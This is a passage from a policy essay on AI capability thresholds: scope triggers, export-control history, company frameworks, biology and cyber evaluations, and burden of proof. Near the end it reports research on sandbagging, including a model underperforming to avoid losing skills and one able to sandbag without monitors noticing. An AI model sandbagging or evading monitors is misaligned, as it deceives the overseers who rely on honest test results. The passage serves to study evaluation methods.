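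Hooker's evidence on biology is harder to answer. xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model, exceeded the 10²³ threshold by a factor of about six, with no clear sign that it was riskier than its predecessors. The threshold also missed general models with some of the same skills. A developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences under half of the training data, and Galactica, a general science model, could already work with such sequences without qualifying as a biological model.

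Compute thresholds may also disadvantage multilingual models, since each extra language tends to require more compute. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has a stake in this. Its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), compares regulating by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the power runs a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

Heim and Koessler concede most of this. In their account, compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They defend compute because it is practical. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and cloud providers can check it without learning developers' secrets. It also rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly exempts people with small budgets. They would use it only to decide which developers must notify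 the government and test their models properly. Similarly, US environmental regulators carry out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

Hooker and Heim and Koessler disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hooker objects to treating 10²⁵ FLOP as the point where danger begins, and Heim and Koessler never say that it is. Their defence of the threshold holds as long as developers who cross it only have to file a form and test the model. It gets weaker as the duties get heavier, and the EU also requires developers to reduce risks and secure the model against theft. Heim and Koessler reply that the details of those duties should depend on test results, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Neither point addresses dangerous models that fall below the threshold and so are not selected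 for testing.

It is also unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper chips and better methods also bring startups and universities above the threshold, and a regulator might raise it to exempt them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that doing so means accepting more risk.

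Hooker and Cohere propose thresholds that change as new models are released. Hooker suggests concentrating on the top 5 to 10% of models by an index of several measures, and Cohere suggests the top scorers on regularly updated benchmarks, grouped by type of model. This would keep the number of tests manageable. But a fixed percentage doesn't account for how many models are dangerous. A regulator that tested the top 5% would do so even if none of them were dangerous, and would skip a dangerous model that ranked just below them. Developers also couldn't know during training whether their model would have to be tested, because that depends on what competitors release.

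### Revenue and research spending

Accountants already measure revenue, and a high revenue threshold exempts startups. California's SB 53 combines revenue with compute. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Revenue alone would be a poor way to decide which models must be tested. Bommasani and colleagues warn that triggers based on company size catch established firms in other industries that are only trying out AI, but miss small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. A supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast milk sales would far exceed a $500 million revenue threshold.

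Training cost is more closely tied to the model itself. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a training-cost threshold of $100 million. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but it is so far below the threshold that the exclusion may not matter.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed looking at a company's total spending on AI research instead. That total would include failed experiments, so the rule would cover a well-funded laboratory with no product or revenue. However, it would also cover every harmless model the laboratory makes, so it suits an audit of the company better than a test of each model. It would also miss a university group that cheaply adapts an open model to a dangerous task.

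### Benchmark scores and official designation

A benchmark measures what a model can do rather than what went into it. But Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer learns the score only after training, which is too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft. A developer who knows that a high score means the model must be tested also has a reason not to try hard on the benchmark.

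Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as models that perform within a year of the best. If that definition decided which models must be tested, the number of tests would rise and fall with the pace of progress, regardless of how the danger changed. Many models would qualify when progress is fast, because last year's top score would be well below the current one, and very few would qualify when progress is slow, because the top score would have barely moved.

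Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring tests for any model that meets at least one of several triggers. One trigger would cover general ability, and the others would cover specific dangers, to catch narrow but dangerous models that a general benchmark misses. They also raise the idea of letting technically competent regulators quickly exempt harmless models. This could remove many false positives at little cost, if governments can hire enough people qualified to judge which models are harmless.

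Officials can also designate models one at a time, as the NSA does for cyber capabilities. The European Commission can do this for general-purpose models below its compute threshold. It may consider a model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and a scientific panel can alert it to models it has overlooked. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This test will include popular models used only for harmless tasks such as summarising meetings, and it can't be applied before release because the number of users isn't yet known.

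Designation gives developers no formula to evade, but officials can only designate a model that someone has noticed. Designation works better for a hosted model that grows popular over several months than for an open-weight model, which may have been copied thousands of times before a panel meets.

### Three triggers applied to six models

Three simple triggers can be compared by which of six existing models they would have selected for testing in August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The triggers are training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, developer revenue above $500 million, and general benchmark performance within a year of the best. Developers or outside researchers estimated the compute figures.

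| Model | Training operations | Worth testing? | Compute | Revenue | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Rightly included | Rightly included | Rightly included |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out | Rightly included |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, for biology | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No | Wrongly included | Wrongly included | Rightly left out |
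| Inflection-2 | About 10²⁵ | No | Wrongly included | Rightly left out | Rightly left out |
| xTrimoPGLM | 6 × 10²³ | No | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Rightly left out |

The third column is a matter of judgement, and "worth testing" doesn't mean "dangerous". Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that July, was one of the most capable models in the world. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best reasoning models of late 2024. Its weights were open, and the company behind it probably had revenue far below $500 million.

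Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California. As a precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, so a test might well have cleared it. But in September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, some of which worked in the laboratory. A certifier would want to examine such a model, but it falls far short of all three triggers for testing.

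The two older general models, Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 405B, are at or above the compute line but well behind the frontier. Inflection-2 dates from November 2023, and better models had long replaced it. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B is more debatable because anyone can download and modify it, but its weights had been public for a year and stronger open models existed, so a certifier had little left to decide.

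The compute trigger classifies two of the six models correctly, the revenue trigger three and the benchmark trigger five. These aren't error rates, because the six models were chosen to show where the triggers fail. The benchmark trigger also has the advantage of using a score that nobody had before training.

The revoked American threshold for biology would have caught Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM. If a regulator combined this threshold with the compute and benchmark triggers, and tested any model that met at least one, it would test all six models, including three false positives. Without the 10²⁵ compute trigger, it would still catch all three models worth testing, and xTrimoPGLM would be the only false positive. But the regulator would not learn about Grok 4 until xAI had finished training it.

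### Arguing that a model above the EU's line is harmless

The EU lets a developer contest its model's classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that this can happen before training is complete. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

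Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer contesting a model's classification bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick, and must base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer therefore couldn't expect to succeed by showing that it has few customers or a cautious release plan. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, it must reject the argument, and the model keeps its classification. Article 52 of the Act, which contains the procedure, sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

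The developer of an outdated model should have a good case for exemption. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a standard that rises as those models improve. On that reading, the developer of a model like Inflection-2 could submit benchmark results showing how far behind it is.

A narrow model may not need the procedure at all, because the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ training operations. But the guidelines give the example of a model above that threshold that isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. This exempts harmless narrow models, but it also exempts a biology model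 like Evo 2.

No developer is publicly known to have used the rebuttal as of December 2026. This may be because enforcement is new. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models on the market before August 2025, which have the best claim to be outdated, also have until August 2027 to comply. Companies may also be embarrassed to document for a regulator how much worse their products are than their competitors'. Some developers may have filed arguments in private, so the lack of known cases isn't evidence that the procedure fails.

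### Export limits on fast computers

Governments have tried a fixed computing limit before. The United States and its allies restricted exports of fast computers because they help with designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. From the early 1990s, officials expressed a machine's speed as its "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation started with each processor's theoretical maximum speed. It counted 64-bit arithmetic in full and 32-bit arithmetic at two-thirds, then added the processors together, typically counting each one after the first at three-quarters. Like training compute, the result was easy to calculate but didn't show how the buyer would use the machine.

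By 1996 the American limits on computer exports depended on the buyer. For about 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian ones. A 1997 law also required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

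In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with designers that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple surrounded the computer with tanks in a television advertisement and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, since the G4 had only crossed a general limit on computers. President Clinton had announced in July that the notice level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait while Congress considered the change. The new level took effect in January 2000, months after the G4 went on sale.

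Japan also put Sony's PlayStation 2 under export control, though for its graphics rather than its MTOPS. The trade ministry did so a few weeks after the console went on sale in March 2000, because its image processing might help to guide missiles. Shipments worth more than 50,000 yen required permission, and a console cost 39,800 yen, so two were enough to exceed the limit. The false positive meant some paperwork for Sony, but it obtained permission and sold the console around the world that autumn.

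The US government raised its limit for civilian buyers in the same group of countries five times in 30 months, a 27-fold increase overall. The limit went from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002.

Raising the limit didn't fix the measure. Buyers could still connect many cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster faster than a machine that required a licence, and the theoretical scores of ordinary processors kept rising. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, then typical of specialised supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of all other processors by 0.3. The government has since raised the limit on the new scale several times too.

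A 2,000-MTOPS computer was as useful to a weapons designer in 2000 as in 1996, but by 2000 anyone could buy one in a shop, so controlling it achieved little and annoyed many people. Regulators raised the limit because control had become futile, not because they had found the computers safe. A regulator who raises the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold because too many models now exceed it should likewise acknowledge that the change is not a finding that those models are safe.

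The six-month wait also shows that the procedure for changing a threshold matters about as much as the threshold itself. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so a threshold set at the frontier will be a quarter of the frontier level a year later. The Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, but Parliament and the member state governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also add other indicators, and Bommasani and colleagues urge policymakers to keep the power to replace a metric. US export officials used MTOPS for more than a decade and raised the limit at least five times before they replaced the measure.

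## Defining a dangerous capability and testing for it

Once a scope trigger has selected a model, the certifier must find out whether it is dangerous. The most direct test would be to let people attempt a real attack with the model's help, but nobody can run that test. Testers instead measure something safer, such as answers to written questions about laboratory work, and infer the danger from the result. How many harmless models they flag depends largely on how well the substitute test matches a real attack.

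### From a feared attack to a test score

A certifier has to specify a threat scenario, the ability an attacker would want from the model, tasks that stand in for that ability, a score that counts as crossing the threshold, and a margin for error. AI developers mostly certify their own models, so they have had to work out all five themselves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for testing its models, covers the biological case with a scenario in which a terrorist group without state backing attacks with a known biological agent. The group's members have a basic technical background, so they would want a model to provide the expert help they lack. OpenAI's stand-in tasks cover five stages, from the idea to the release, and include questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure fails. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in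 advance, a score that suggests the model may have the ability. OpenAI doesn't publish these scores in the framework. To leave a margin, it tests the model at its strongest, with the best available tools and in a version that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

The cyber case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The feared scenario is that someone uses the model to break into military or industrial systems. For that, the model would have to find flaws that nobody has reported yet, called zero-days, and turn them into working attacks on well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers during training.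 OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in its attacks.

Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped from the browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. OpenAI's announcement gives no score that would have counted as crossing the threshold. OpenAI's margin came from a decision rule, under which it had begun treating Astra as possibly over the threshold weeks earlier, when its tests could no longer rule that out.

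Other developers have tried to build the margin into the tests. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests that would give a warning about a sixfold increase in training compute before a model became dangerous. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Google DeepMind sets a lower alert score that a model should reach before the real threshold. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert score for cyberattacks, though the company judged the model to be still below the threshold.

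No later step corrects a mistake in the scenario, and better test questions wouldn't reveal it. For example, if terrorist groups fail mainly because they can't get materials, a model could answer every laboratory question correctly and still add little danger.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall, meaning that most of the models it flags are dangerous and that it flags most of the dangerous ones. It has no good way to check either, because a company releases only a few frontier models a year and nobody knows for certain which of them are dangerous.

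### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. Anthropic's CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 covers novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party guide, reproduces the wording of CB-1. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, describes the current CB-2 in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The Google DeepMind wording is from its September 2025 framework, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

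| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background | Creating known threats, through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a threat with no human involved |
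| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage; the model must "significantly help" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Anyone developing a novel weapon | Doing without world-leading specialists from start to finish |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
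| OpenAI High, cyber | Attackers | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody; the model works alone | Zero-day attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind cyber uplift 1 | Attackers | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

These thresholds overlap but differ. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires only that a novice can create a known agent. Anthropic's CB-1 also covers deploying the weapon, which must be capable of catastrophic damage. As written, a model that helped people grow a pathogen but not spread it could meet the High threshold without reaching CB-1.

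Google DeepMind's thresholds are closer to a measure of risk than of hazard. Expected harm depends on the model, how many people would attempt an attack, and how well society could respond. Two certifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the threshold because one thinks fewer people would attempt an attack.

None of the important adjectives and adverbs comes with a number, so a certifier has to decide how much help is "meaningful", how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened". In the newsletter critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found it unclear which capability the High threshold for biology describes. ailabwatch was content with the High threshold for AI self-improvement because it did not consider models below that level frightening in that respect.

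OpenAI's procedure also leaves room for judgment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, receives the scores and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, hasn't crossed it, or needs deeper study. The framework calls this a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendation. This flexibility lets experts disregard a score they know to be misleading, but it also means an outsider with the same scores couldn't work out the verdict.

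In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks often lost marks for imprecision, such as not stating a level of risk that the company would refuse to exceed. We can't tell from a low score whether a company flags too many models or too few.

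A company can also reword its own threshold. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, which had described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas, the new version covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. About two weeks later, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model met CB-1 but not CB-2. The new definition is more specific, which should make it easier to apply consistently, but it also looks harder to meet. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have met the old definition.

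### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models had overtaken experts on some written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists scored about 22% on questions from their own specialities. If such scores tracked danger closely, a novice using o3 should have been about as capable as one advised by an expert over the phone.

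Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

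The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The other results look a little better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the model group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks in the study. It estimated that models improved performance on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that people did worse with models.

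The chat logs show possible reasons why high test scores didn't carry over. Models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments or reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two in five people in the model group never gave a model a photograph to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

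The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak, and it does not prove that the models of 2025 were harmless.

It also doesn't settle whether those models met a threshold worded like OpenAI's. The pooled analysis estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for the three central tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that estimate implies that about 9% would succeed with a model, with an interval from about 5% to 16%. Someone would still have to decide whether two extra successes per 100 novices are "meaningful".

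Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, and people's skill in using them, keep improving. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. The two findings don't contradict each other, because saving an expert time is different from getting a novice through a laboratory procedure. No comparable public trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. The tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might help a lot or hardly at all.

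### A simulated network attack

Cyber tests can be more realistic, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

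A complete takeover of a network is easier to interpret than a test score. A certifier who knew only that a model completed an average of 16 of an attack's 32 steps would have to guess how much harm a partial attack could do, and it might do none. If the model takes over the network, the certifier knows that it can carry out that kind of attack on that kind of network.

It is less clear how closely AISI's test network resembles a real one. It had no staff watching for intruders and lacked some common defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The result is still alarming for the many organisations with weak defences.

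The two fields also differ in how long testing takes. A tester can run a simulated attack ten times and have results well within a 30-day government review like the one in Executive Order 14409. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. By then, developers had replaced the models it tested. Certifiers will probably have to keep relying on written proxies for biological danger when making release decisions, and use occasional trials to find out how inaccurate those proxies are.

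### Counting a threshold as crossed when tests can't exclude it

Several developers treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when their tests can't rule it out. They knowingly accept false positives because they think an unnecessary safeguard does less harm than a missed danger. Whether that is true depends on how much harm each error would do.

Suppose a regulator had defined a dangerous model as one that doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The estimate from the trial with novices, a factor of 1.4, is below that threshold, but its interval extends to 2.62. With the same data, a certifier would pass the models of mid-2025 if the rule required proof of danger, but flag them if it required ruling danger out.

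The burden of proof affects developers' incentive to test well. If a certifier has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer gains from small, sloppy tests because they rarely prove anything. Requiring the developer to rule out danger gives it a reason to pay for better tests, since sloppy ones would leave its model under restrictions. Better tests may not help a developer whose model is close to the threshold, where even a careful test will leave some doubt.

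OpenAI applied the rule to biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. No later study has settled whether it could. The closest evidence comes from the trial, which doesn't list ChatGPT agent among its models but did include o3 and, for its last two weeks, GPT-5. The trial also included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released that model in May 2025 with stricter protections, although it was unsure whether they were necessary, according to the AI news site gentic.news. The trial found a modest benefit, which makes a false positive somewhat more likely for models of that generation, but the interval was wide, so the precaution may have been justified.

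GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI again said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* had rated the model's predecessor below High. *Model Evaluation*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, then found the new model "materially similar" to that predecessor. The new model scored 86% on network security tasks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, but it had trouble keeping track of attacks with many stages. Irregular called the High label a conservative posture.

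This looks like a false positive, but it could also mean that OpenAI had underestimated the predecessor. Two similar models would likely fall on opposite sides of a threshold if both were close to it and the company had become more cautious. Because of the High label, OpenAI sent suspicious requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, OpenAI said it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A month later the company extended High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Any false positives could then also affect people who had no interest in programming.

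The same rule led OpenAI to act early on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and had automated monitors check everything the model did as an agent. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted later that month, monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that conclusion before acting, the model would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

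Outside tests support the finding that Astra was much more capable than earlier models, but they don't show that it met the threshold. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for approved security workers, as Critical. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian report on the variant's system card, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 such challenges and Astra solved 96. GPT-6 Cyber defeated none of the fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases.

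Astra failed against every fully hardened target in Irregular's outside test, but OpenAI's own experts had watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both results can be true, because OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The Critical threshold refers to many hardened systems, so a sceptic could argue from Irregular's test alone that Astra isn't Critical. The published evidence that Astra can break into many such systems is weaker. It consists of those two targets and a set of flaws in one JavaScript engine, though OpenAI may have more that it can't publish safely.

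Anthropic has met the same difficulty with its threshold for AI systems that do AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such assessments alone, Anthropic had already committed, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model reached the threshold. This commitment makes the threshold judgment matter less, but it also means writing reports for models that may not need them.

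gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", and it proposes intermediate warning levels. The argument is sound where a developer acts only on proof, but under a "cannot rule out" rule the same gaps bias verdicts the other way. Labels and safeguards can also come apart. With Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2.

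### The comparison baseline

Every measure of uplift needs a baseline, meaning the tools the certifier assumes people already have, such as search engines or older models. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

OpenAI compares the help a novice gets in biology with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. The trial with novices used the internet of 2025 without AI as its baseline. A third possible baseline is the best model already on the market.

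If each new model is compared only with those already on the market, a large danger can build up in steps that are each too small to cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and each model raises that chance by a factor of 1.3 over the one before. No model ever crosses the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third does when compared with a baseline from a fixed starting year, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. After five models, the factor is about 3.7.

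A fixed baseline produces false positives. Once a model that anyone can download has crossed a threshold, later models with the same ability will cross it too. A certifier who holds one of them back may protect nobody, because the earlier release already made the ability available and can't be undone. It takes some care to establish that a later model adds no risk, though, since it might be easier to use or make fewer mistakes, and either could matter a great deal to a novice.

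OpenAI keeps the fixed baseline for biology and takes other developers' releases into account later, when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's model would keep its label but could have fewer restrictions.

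Baselines without AI are also getting harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI companies' websites and the AI summaries in search engines to keep their control group from using AI models. Even so, 4 of the group's 76 members admitted occasionally using AI tools for the study. To test a model against the tools of 2021, a researcher would have to undo several more years of changes to the web, and participants would still remember what they had already learned from chatbots.

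### Scores that are too low

The opposite error, which researchers call under-elicitation, occurs when a test fails to bring out a dangerous ability that the model has. A tester may phrase the questions badly, withhold tools that a real attacker would have, or stop too soon. The model then looks safer than it is, and a "cannot rule out" rule won't help if the tester wrongly believes the test has ruled out the danger.

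Developers have made basic mistakes of this kind. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had run some tests without standard techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began to track such gaps.

Test results also depend on how much computing testers allow. In March 2026, AISI researchers reported that models got up to 59% further through simulated attacks when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. That improvement takes money but no special skill, so a certifier with a small budget would underestimate what a well-funded criminal could do with the same model.

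Models with open weights need a more demanding test because anyone who downloads them can retrain them. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers fine-tune a model before judging it if the company plans to publish the weights. Using the same procedure on a hosted model that users can't retrain could overstate the danger and produce a false positive.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 records the model saying it thought someone was testing it. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score, but it would allow a model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on multiplication problems after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic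 skills.

Testers hope to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests, by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. The company also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

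If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true score. The upper bound guards against a dangerous model that hides an ability, but if the suspicion is wrong, it overestimates a harmless model's ability.

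## Limits that caught harmless products: food additives, lead and security software

Most capability thresholds for AI are limits on hazard rather than risk, and lawmakers have long written similar limits for other products. American rules on food additives and on lead in children's products, and an international export control on hacking tools, all caught things that officials or security experts considered harmless. In each case, it mattered greatly who had the power to correct the mistake.

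### A ban on anything that gives animals cancer

Since 1958, American law has required companies to show that a food additive is safe before they sell it. Under an amendment from Representative James Delaney of New York, no additive counts as safe if the government finds that it causes cancer "when ingested by man or animal". Congress wrote a similar clause for colour additives in 1960, and both are known as the Delaney Clause. The clause sets no minimum dose. It applies however little of the substance people eat, and even if the substance causes cancer in rats in a way that couldn't happen in humans. In 1977 no other American law on toxic substances left regulators so little discretion, according to *Appendix III* of a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

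Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, defended this strictness to Congress in 1960. He testified that nobody could say with any assurance how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials would have no sound basis for using discretion if they had it. Scientists would use their judgement only to decide whether a substance caused cancer in test animals. Flemming promised to ask Congress for more authority if science ever found a way to set safe doses. *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a D.C. Circuit appeals court decision on the clause, quotes his testimony at length.

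That position was reasonable in 1960, but the clause covered more substances as testing improved. The cosmetics industry told the court that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The animal list included vitamins C and D. The court thought the industry was exaggerating the threat to the food supply, partly because the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe.

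### Saccharin

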